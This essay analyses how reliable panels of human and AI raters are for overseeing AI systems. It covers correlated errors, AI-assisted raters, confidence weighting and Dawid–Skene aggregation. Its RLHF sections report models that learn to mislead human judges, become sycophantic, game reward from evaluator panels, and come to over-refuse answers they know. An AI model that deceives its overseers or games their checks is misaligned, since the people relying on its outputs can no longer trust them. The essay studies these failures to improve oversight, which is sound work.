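The researchers looked for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that differed only in wording. For requests the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings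 differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave lower harm ratings, by 13.2 points on average. Averaging would not remove this difference as it would random noise. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. A developer who pools everyone's answers may therefore train a more permissive system than the consistent raters would choose.

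I doubt that all of this comes from missing preferences. Someone who scores nearly every request above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may be more consistent partly because their scores fall in a narrow range. Removing raters at random would also change some close votes. If the filter mostly removes lenient people, it replaces one group's values with another's. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

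The cheapest suggestion is to show raters a few items twice. When one rater on a panel of five disagrees with the rest, the developer can't tell from the votes whether that rater made a mistake or holds a different view, but the rater's second answer can suggest which. Repeating items won't help the developer discover that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because both will give the same answers again. The developer has to ask them what they meant.

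## When raters make the same mistakes

The jury theorem's gains depend on raters making mistakes independently. If five raters all miss that the model counted the inspection fee twice in the bridge calculation, their vote is no better than one person's opinion. Most real panels fall between this case and full independence.

### The effective number of raters

A common way to measure the overlap is the correlation between raters' errors, ρ. It is 0 if knowing where one rater went wrong doesn't help to predict where another will, and 1 if they go wrong on exactly the same items. For *n* raters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

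effective number of raters = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The formula comes from the variance of an average. When scores are correlated, that variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The effective number is the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance.

Five raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3 independent raters. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so no panel with this correlation can count as more than about 3.3 independent raters.

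| Correlation ρ | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters | 100 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for numerical estimates. The arithmetic is closely related to the Spearman–Brown formula, but that formula uses no answer key, so it counts the variation that raters share as information about the items, even when that variation comes from shared mistakes that averaging can't remove.

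The formula is exact for averages, including the average score a panel gives to a chatbot. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In one comparison, the judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. Treating every vote as independent gave a statistically significant result, but treating each pair as one observation did not. On one of the four tasks reported, the choice between these methods changed the conclusion in 28% of comparisons. A developer who compares two chatbots using a panel of people could also wrongly treat every vote as independent.

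The effective number of raters is only a rough guide for majority votes. In all three rows of the next table, single raters are right 75% of the time on average, and three raters count as about 1.8 independent ones.

| Accuracy of single raters on yes-or-no items | ρ | Vote of three | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half, 50% on half | 0.33 | 75.0% | 75% |
| 87.5% on four fifths, 25% on one fifth | 0.33 | 79.7% | 80% |
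| 95% on three fifths, 45% on two fifths | 0.32 | 76.6% | 60% |

A large panel's accuracy depends on how many items most of its raters get wrong, which can't be worked out from the correlation between their errors alone. It also depends on how accurate each rater is. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading AI judges shared so many errors that they were worth only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority vote was 93.3% accurate. A mixed set of eleven was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was only 91.5% accurate because it included weaker judges.

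### Predicted and measured accuracy

Five independent raters who are each right 75.1% of the time would reach about 90% accuracy by majority vote. The fact-checking panels that Jain and colleagues studied had slightly more than five ratings per sentence but reached only 80.6%. They achieved a little over a third of the predicted gain, or about two thirds if the 84.7% in the paper's appendix is correct. On SafeAgent, the household robot task, three independent raters at 82.9% would reach about 92%. The panels reached 84.7%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

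Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the answer key. If a reference answer is wrong, every rater who gets the item right is marked wrong, so their correct answers are counted as a shared mistake. Shi and colleagues mention a SafeAgent item, "slice the potato without guidance", where they consider the official answer, that the robot should refuse, debatable.

If a tenth of SafeAgent's reference answers were wrong, the most the study allowed for, independent raters with a measured accuracy of 82.9% would really be right about 91% of the time. A panel of three would then score about 88% against those answers. Wrong reference answers could therefore account for roughly half of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

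Correlation also makes unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong on about one item in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 on the simulation's own scale, they were all wrong on about one item in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, on about one in 66.

Real AI judges can do even worse. In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

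### Why uneven difficulty counts as shared error

Mixed difficulty makes errors correlated even among raters who have never met, as in the earlier coin-flip example, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose every rater has the same chance of being right on a given item, *p*ᵢ, but this chance varies between items. Two raters who work separately are both right on an item with probability *p*ᵢ². The average of *p*ᵢ² over all items is larger than the square of the average accuracy *p*, and the difference is exactly the variance of *p*ᵢ. Dividing by the variance of a single right-or-wrong score gives:

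ρ = variance of *p*ᵢ / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

In the coin-flip example (the table's top row), the variance is 0.0625 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.1875, so the correlation is 0.33. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes the same effect in AI models.

Engineers have the same problem with backup software. Even when several teams write the same program separately, their versions tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to process correctly than others. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits Eckhardt and Lee with the idea that inputs differ in difficulty.

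Uneven difficulty and shared error are therefore statistically the same here. A confusing item and a bias shared by all raters both lower *p*ᵢ, and one can't tell from the votes alone which is responsible. For example, the SafeAgent results are about what one would expect if separate raters were right 95% of the time on 81% of the items and 30% of the time on the other 19%. Single raters would then score 82.7% and panels of three 84.5%. More votes can't correct the errors on the low-accuracy items, as *Odds Law* (2026) also points out.

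Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine AI judges, and suggested that the lack of independence is specific to AI. But the human estimate came from drawing ten labels at random for each item from 100 people's answers, which removes every source of correlation except differences between items. The reference answer was also the most popular answer among those same 100 people, so no item could count as misleading for them. A real panel scored against an outside answer key could do much worse.

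Kohli's finding that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the AI judges' shortfall also depends on how one measures difficulty. The calculation sorted items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and using ten groups instead raised the figure to 13.5%. The items people disagree about are also not necessarily the ones AI judges get wrong. Sorting items by how many of the AI judges got them wrong would have made difficulty explain nearly all of the shortfall.

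An item's difficulty depends partly on who rates it and how. Raters who all rely on the same web page may misjudge a sentence that a specialist could easily assess. When raters make the same mistake, a developer should therefore check whether different raters, instructions or tools would prevent it.

### Instructions and surface cues

Raters usually receive the same instructions and training, which can lead them to miss the same errors. If a guide tells them to check the arithmetic in each step of the bridge calculation, they may all confirm that every sum is right without asking whether a fee appears twice.

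*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI contractors who review other contractors' work follow shared guidance on spotting AI use, with signs such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Every reviewer could wrongly suspect a contractor who naturally writes that way. Reviewers are told to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, which should reduce the risk.

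A developer could measure the effect of instructions by giving each half of a panel a different guide and checking whether errors are more correlated within the halves than between them. Hossain and colleagues ran a similar test on AI judges, using two styles of prompt. On their main dataset, judges given the same style of prompt were no more correlated than judges given different styles. People might respond differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that new wording will produce independent opinions.

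Raters may also respond to the same surface cues, such as a confident tone, and training on human approval can favour errors that come with those cues. The form of the question can also lead raters to the same mistake. Shi and colleagues used some logic puzzles that call for three answers, and looked at cases in which a rule for choosing between people's answers and an AI model's wrongly chose the people's. In five of six cases involving Claude Sonnet and all six involving Gemini, two of the three people had answered "unknown, unknown, unknown". Many other wrong answers were possible, but people who couldn't solve the puzzle may have found this one the most natural.

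On other questions, raters make different mistakes. In the same study, three unassisted raters had to name a Danish film director whose birth year fitted two clues. One correctly named Nicolas Winding Refn and the other two named two different directors, so no wrong answer got more than one vote.

### Seeing other people's answers

Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no items. If they work separately, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If two of them see the third's answer before giving their own, and each copies it half of the time, the vote is right only 72.1% of the time. The panel looks more certain because all three raters agree on 63% of items instead of 37%, but a unanimous verdict is right 80% of the time instead of 93%.

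In the best-known experiment on this effect, published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate quantities such as crime figures over several rounds, and let some of them see other people's estimates between rounds. The estimates moved closer together and people became more confident, but the group's average didn't become correspondingly more accurate. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites this work for the claim that social influence can amplify correlated errors.

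Influence can also help. In a reply the same year, Simon Farrell noted that individual estimates had improved, even though the crowd as a whole had gained little. In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported that group averages became more accurate when people saw the estimates of a few others in a network with no central member. People whose first estimates were accurate tended to change them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. When everyone could see one central person's estimate, the average moved towards it, whether or not it was accurate.

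These experiments used numerical estimates, which people can adjust slightly after seeing someone else's. A rater who sees only another rater's "safe" or "unsafe" has less information, and can only keep or reverse their own verdict. Seeing the reasons may be better than seeing the verdict, since Bang and Frith report that a well-argued opinion generally sways people more than one merely stated with confidence. A developer who wants both a vote and a discussion should therefore collect private verdicts first.

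### One assistant for the whole panel

An AI assistant can influence raters who never see each other's answers. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. With Top-N help, Claude Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each but no confidence levels. With subtask help, Gemini split the item into smaller questions and filled in its high-confidence answers, which raters could change.

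Help made panels less accurate on items that the models got wrong. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Top-N help on items that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtask help on items that Gemini got wrong. Where the models were right, Top-N help raised panel accuracy by 7.3 points and subtask help by 11.5. These gains and losses largely offset each other, so overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Top-N help and 64.5% with subtask help. Panels with Top-N help corrected Sonnet on only about 7% of all items, compared with 12.7% for panels without help.

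Pooling also became less useful. The following averages weight the study's eight test sets by size.

| Help | Single rater | Panel of three | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 64.6% | +5.7 |
| Top-N | 60.8% | 63.3% | +2.5 |
| Subtasks | 63.7% | 66.5% | +2.8 |

Assisted raters did better individually but gained only about half as much from voting, as you would expect if they had started to make the same mistakes. The drop was largest on CulturalBench, whose questions have four true-or-false parts. The gain there fell from 10.8 points to 4.7 with Top-N help and 3.9 with subtask help. Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers. Higher individual accuracy doesn't explain the drop, because the formula for varied wrong answers predicts a gain of 14 to 15 points at all three levels of accuracy.

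The effect on safety judgements is more worrying. When SafeAgent items described an unsafe plan in detail, unassisted panels rejected it 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with Top-N help and 84.9% with subtask help. Listing alternative answers did little to correct Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the list also included the right one, raters who chose from the list picked it only 11% of the time on the deception task, Liar's Bench, and 16% on the chatbot preference task, Attune.

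In one Liar's Bench item, an assistant said an answer meant for the user's demographic was "statistically less likely", which presumed that the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive. With Top-N help, which included a strong argument that the statement was truthful, two of three raters said it was not deceptive.

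Raters who share help don't always give the same wrong answer. On the question about the Danish director, raters with subtask help started from different facts that Gemini had filled in and named three different directors, all wrong. A vote among them couldn't recover the right answer either, but the disagreement would at least alert the developer.

Shi and colleagues did not randomise the comparison. They collected the three sets of ratings in separate studies, with different people rating each dataset in each condition, so the groups may have differed in skill. The standalone models used for comparison could search the web on FACTS and CulturalBench, but the assistants could not. This probably contributed to Top-N's poor results on FACTS, where panel accuracy fell by 26.3 points. The study therefore can't show exactly how much harm the help did, but the same pattern appeared with two models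 and two kinds of help, which makes chance differences between groups a less likely explanation.

Jain and colleagues found a form of help that avoided the problem. They divided human fact-checkers into ten separate groups and varied what an AI fact-checker showed each group. They then compared accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. Some raters saw the AI's search results and quotations from websites, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they did about as well as unassisted raters (64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be chance).

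Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence seem to have reached their own conclusions. Pooling their judgments still worked well, with a gain of 9.4 points on these sentences.

Once the raters had more practice, however, evidence alone no longer made a significant difference, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate. Shared evidence can also create new shared errors, because every rater may believe the same unreliable page if the search returns one.

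Another option is not to show people the AI's verdict at all. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements using 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. In the other, a person and the AI judged each case separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. The second arrangement was more accurate on every dataset, by 4.45 points overall.

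But separate judgements did almost 12 points worse where the AI was wrong. When the first person had disagreed with a wrong AI verdict, the second person also disagreed with it only 47% of the time. The second person had not seen the AI's answer, so people and AI systems can find the same cases misleading without influencing each other. By contrast, people who reached the right answer themselves and then received wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time.

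This suggests asking raters for their own verdict before showing them any help, which Shi and colleagues also propose testing. The drawback is that raters may then reject correct help. People in Berger and colleagues' data accepted correct advice only 34% of the time when it contradicted them. That drawback may be acceptable to a developer whose raters are there to catch an AI system's mistakes.

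### Chatbots that raters consult on their own

Developers can't control AI help they don't know about. In September 2026, Cox reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI in their work. One contractor said people used it "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using it for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which hires such contractors, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

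This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a few anonymous contractors, so it doesn't show how many raters use chatbots or how often. The number of dismissals doesn't show this either, because it includes only people reviewers caught. OpenAI's reviewers have to rely on their own judgement because their guidance forbids AI detection tools as unreliable.

Even a few chatbot users can make a panel of three much less accurate, because two raters who copy the same chatbot decide the vote. Suppose each person and the chatbot are right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If three people work without the chatbot, their majority vote is 9.4 percentage points more accurate than a single rater. If each has a 30% chance of copying the chatbot, the gain falls to about 7 points, and at 60% it falls to about 3.

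A more accurate chatbot could hide the problem. If it is right 88% of the time, raters who copy it will score better than they would alone, and the developer may think the panel has improved. But the panel will have become worse at correcting the chatbot's mistakes. If the output under review comes from the same model as the chatbot, or a similar one, those may be the mistakes the developer most needs people to find.

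Raters in oversight research may already have had some of this hidden help. Shi and colleagues told SafeAgent raters not to use outside help, but the instructions they checked for the other tasks didn't say whether raters could search the web, and they don't know what raters did. Some of their "unassisted" raters may therefore have used an AI assistant. If so, the study understates how much independent people differ from AI models.

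Some raters are careless without using a chatbot. Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and who doubted that this mattered much with hundreds of other people rating too. It would matter a great deal on a panel of three. If two independent raters are each right 75% of the time and the third flips a coin, their majority vote is right 75% of the time, no better than one conscientious rater.

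Developers could look for raters who copy from chatbots by mixing in items with known answers that popular chatbots get wrong. A rater who repeatedly gives the chatbots' wrong answers on items that other people usually get right is probably consulting one. The test would need new items regularly, because newer chatbots will stop making the old mistakes.

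## Outputs that mislead most raters

An item can mislead even careful raters who have never met and use no chatbot. In the bridge example, most people will accept the model's figure of 90% for the cracked beam, so a yes-or-no vote on it does worse than a single rater. A developer might hope to avoid this by giving more weight to raters who are sure of their answers.

### Following the more confident person

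Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this idea on pairs who never met. In the first study, 38 students worked alone, deciding which of two brief displays contained an odd pattern and rating their confidence. Koriat then matched them into 19 pairs and took the more confident partner's answer to each item, after adjusting for differences in the students' overall confidence. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partner, and beat the better partner in 18 of the 19 pairs.

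Most people get most items of that kind right, so Koriat also analysed people's judgements of which of two irregular lines was longer and which of two shapes was larger. These tasks deliberately included many drawings that mislead people.

| Whose answer counts | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident partner | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Better partner overall | 82.5% | 26.6% |
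| Less confident partner | 79.2% | 31.9% |

The low figures in the last column are expected, because Koriat sorted the items by whether most people got them right. The finding is that the less confident partner did best on the misleading items. Koriat found a similar pattern with general-knowledge questions, although the loss on the misleading ones was small enough to be due to chance.

Koriat's explanation is that people answer from a handful of clues that come to mind, pick the answer that most of the clues support, and feel confident if the clues agree. People with similar experience draw on much the same clues. Most of what people know about Australian cities suggests that Sydney is the capital, so those who say Sydney tend to be surer than those who correctly say Canberra. Confidence therefore rises with the number of other people who would give the same answer, and it indicates accuracy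 only when the popular answer is right. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* reports this pattern across a wide range of subjects, though most of the evidence comes from one laboratory.

Discussion doesn't necessarily make raters more accurate. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat (2015) had 40 real pairs compare lines individually and then agree on an answer. Half of the items were misleading. Overall accuracy hardly changed (57.7% alone, 57.2% together) because discussion improved answers to the ordinary items but worsened answers to the misleading ones. When pairs agreed on a wrong answer to a misleading item, their average confidence rose from 72% to 80%. A developer who rechecked only low-confidence verdicts would have missed these errors.

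Neither partner could easily prove which line was longer. Koriat cites a 2014 study by Trouche and colleagues in which people solving reasoning problems often adopted the right answer after hearing a good argument for it, even when the person supporting that answer had been less confident. In a discussion, a rater who can count through the 1,000 beams might persuade the others to reject the 90% figure.

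If developers could recognise misleading items in advance, they could follow the less confident rater on those items only. Jarrett (2012) reports in *When are two heads better than one?* that the psychologist Ralph Hertwig raised this possibility as an open question. Koriat points out that an observer who doesn't know the answers can't tell misleading items from the rest. In that case, whether a panel helps depends on how common misleading items are.

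### One hundred flawed outputs

Suppose each rater independently catches 70% of the ordinary flaws in an AI system's outputs but only 30% of the misleading flaws. Three raters deciding by majority vote would then catch 78.4% of the ordinary flaws and 21.6% of the misleading ones.

| Ordinary flaws | Misleading flaws | Caught by one rater | Caught by a panel of three | Caught by a panel of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
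| 90 | 10 | 66 | 73 | 82 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 34 | 27 | 18 |

The raters are equally skilled in every row. Changing only the mixture of flaws turns a gain of seven into a loss of seven, and a larger panel magnifies both effects. A developer who tested panels on the first mixture would reasonably adopt them, but would get worse results than from a single rater if later outputs resembled the last row.

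### How training changes the mixture

Koriat chose how many misleading items to include, and such items are probably a minority in everyday quizzes. They may be more common among the outputs of an AI system trained on raters' approval, because the training removes the flaws that raters notice and leaves those they miss.

A simple model of how fast the mixture can shift starts with 90 ordinary flaws and 10 misleading ones. In each round, raters check the outputs, and training eliminates every flaw they catch. New raters, who are as likely as the previous ones to catch each kind of flaw, then check what is left.

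| Rounds | Flaws left with one rater | Share misleading | Flaws left with a panel of three | Share misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 34.0 | 21% | 27.3 | 29% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 59% | 5.7 | 84% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 88% | 3.0 | 99% |

The total number of flaws falls with either method, so training on approval helps here. After one round, the panel has left fewer flaws than single raters would because it removes ordinary flaws faster. By the fifth round it has left more, and nearly all of them are misleading. Real training changes how often a system produces each kind of output rather than deleting flaws one by one, and it can also create new flaws.

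Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics for one kind of error, agreeing with a user's false belief. In the usual idealised model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight that rises exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It follows that:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

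If 20% of a system's answers agreed with the user's mistake before training, and agreeing answers have on average three times the weight of correcting answers, the share that agree rises to 43%. If correcting answers have the higher average weight, that share falls.

Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the system agreed with the user's error more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

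### Do people get worse at spotting errors?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. For each task, the judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences.

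| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the individual judges, depending on the set-up, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. On the reading task, judges caught more than half of the wrong answers before training and about a third after. If the averages for the task-specific reward had applied to every wrong answer, a panel of three would have done better than one judge before training and worse after, as in the 100-output example. The panel would have caught 63% of wrong answers before training, compared with 59% for one judge, and 28% after, compared with 35%.

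Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, criticized the training itself. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and that the reward model received no story at all. The system therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still earn reward for answers that sounded correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy.

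The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* is a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defend the missing story as a stand-in for raters who have no time to check a long text, and say that many developers shorten inputs too.

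Given the critique, the 2024 figures are a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. They are still informative about the narrower case where whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. Scalable oversight is meant for that case, although real raters usually have more information than a reward model that wasn't given the story.

A later experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the same conclusion. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression.

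### Panels of reward models

No experiment described here compared the errors that remained after training a system on verdicts from single human raters with those that remained after training on verdicts from panels. Researchers have made a similar comparison using reward models, which are inexpensive enough to run in groups.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined the scores of five reward models. A system generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score. That summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five models that differed only in the last stage of training, and 90% with five models trained separately from the start. Combining scores therefore worked better when the models had less in common.

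Even the more varied panels of reward models shared faults. Training a chat assistant against one of these panels increased the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a system towards outputs unlike any the reward models learned from, and that all the models can misjudge these outputs in the same way. Checking for disagreement among the models would then miss the error.

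Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone cannot reveal an error that every judge shares. Suppose every judge gives two extra points to confident answers. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were two points better, so telling the two cases apart requires outside information about quality.

They also derive an upper limit on how far the winning answer's score can overstate its quality, on average, when a system picks the best-scoring of *K* candidates. The limit is proportional to the square root of the product of log *K* and the variance of the panel's average error. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of judges lowers the limit by only 45% compared with one judge. Searching 1,000 candidates instead of 10 raises it by 73%, which cancels nearly all of that benefit.

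Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw the same limit in practice. They trained a model on school mathematics problems and based its reward on four different AI models' estimates of how likely its answers were to be correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the four rated highly even when the answer was wrong.

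Most raters on a panel can also reject the same good output. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict AI judge rejected eleven of a model's twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions, although it had known them all before. A majority vote of five judges barely helped. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained on its verdicts refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, because the models refused less often on other subjects.

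### Different raters and known answers

People trained in statistics would be much less likely to accept the 90% figure for the beam, so a developer can look for raters who tend to make different mistakes instead of adding more raters of the same kind.

One well-informed rater on a panel may not be enough, however. Suppose an expert catches 90% of the misleading flaws, two other raters catch 30% each, and their errors are otherwise independent. A majority vote then catches 47%, which is more than double the 22% for three ordinary raters but far below the expert's 90%. With two experts and one ordinary rater, the vote catches 86%.

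Better information can also change what raters miss. In a human study of a simulated marketplace, *RLHS* (2025) found that people's satisfaction with an RLHF-trained assistant dropped sharply once they saw the outcome. A model trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account was more truthful. This approach suits purchases better than an estimate of thirty years of bridge repairs. Raters can't wait thirty years to check the estimate, so they would need a simulation that predicts the repairs well.

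The developer can also test raters on items with known answers, which supply the outside information that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires. A few known answers may also help a lot in training. When Rentschler and Roberts used a single AI evaluator and showed it the true answer to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With only 1%, it fell slightly instead of collapsing. Human raters might not benefit as much, since telling them the answer to one item doesn't help them judge the next.

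If the developer takes an audit's flawed outputs only from those that earlier raters rejected, the audit will omit the flaws that everyone missed. The outputs should also come from the current version of the system, because training may have changed the mixture of outputs since the last audit.

A respectable overall score can still hide the problem. With 270 ordinary and 30 misleading flaws, raters like those in the 100-output example would catch 66%. The developer would need to sort the flaws by type, such as arithmetic slips and misused probabilities, to discover that raters catch only 30% of one type. Thirty examples are enough to show that this rate is below half, because the margin of error is about 16 points either way.

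The known answers must also come from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes as the raters. Running a program or measuring the beam is safer than asking three more people to read the same explanation. Where no exact check exists, Afrin and Shihab recommend comparing two sources that work in different ways, so that mistakes in one answer key aren't counted as shared errors.

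## Rules for combining raters other than a majority vote

A majority vote uses only the raters' verdicts. A developer can also record who gave each verdict, how sure the rater was and what they expected other people to say. Some rules use this information to overturn a wrong majority. Other rules change how many raters must report a problem before the developer acts.

### Weighting raters by estimated skill

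A developer who knew the right answers could measure each rater's accuracy and give the better raters more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this without an answer key. They studied errors in patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. Their method estimates the answers using the raters' estimated accuracy, updates the accuracy estimates using those answers, and repeats.

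Suppose raters A, B and C each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same 100 items.

| How they voted | Items | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 13 | 68% | 38% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 21 | 87% | 90% |

In the simplified version that Gao and Zhou (2013) analyse in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, each rater has a single accuracy, and the calculation can start from the majority vote:

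1. Treat the majority's answers as correct for now. A agrees with them on 87 items and B and C on 79 each, so the estimated accuracies are 87%, 79% and 79%.
2. Use these accuracies to work out how likely each answer is. When A disagrees with the other two, the odds that A is right are (0.87 / 0.13) × (0.21 / 0.79)² = 0.47, which is a 32% chance.
3. Estimate the accuracies again, giving partial credit. On each of those 13 items, A gets 0.32 of a correct answer and B and C get 0.68. A's accuracy is now 85%, and theirs is 74%.
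4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The estimated accuracies settle at 90% for A and 70% for B and C. The estimated probability that A is right when B and C both disagree with it passes 50% in the seventh round and ends at 62%, so the method overturns the majority on all 13 of these items. If the raters' errors are independent, the final answers are right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the majority vote. Following A on every item would be just as accurate, but the developer had no other way of knowing that A was the best rater.

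The original version of Dawid and Skene's method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, which matters if raters often miss flaws but rarely reject good work. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the rules using three simulated raters per item. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7% of the labels, and a majority vote recovered 85.4%. When the raters' error rates depended on the true answer, the difference was larger, at 88.1% against 79.4%. In another simulation, *STABLEVAL* (2026) made as many as 40% of the raters adversarial. The majority vote got much worse, while Dawid and Skene's method had the smallest errors.

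Real raters may judge too few items for their accuracy to be estimated precisely. If a rater gets 16 of 20 items right, the margin of error on that 80% accuracy is about 18 percentage points either way, even when the correct answers are known.

### When skill weights backfire

Shared errors can make the method worse than a single rater. Suppose B and C now copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, while A works alone and is right 90% of the time. B and C always agree, and A agrees with them on about 66% of items. The method therefore estimates that B and C are always right and that A is right only about 66% of the time. Its answers are right 70% of the time, 20 percentage points less than A's.

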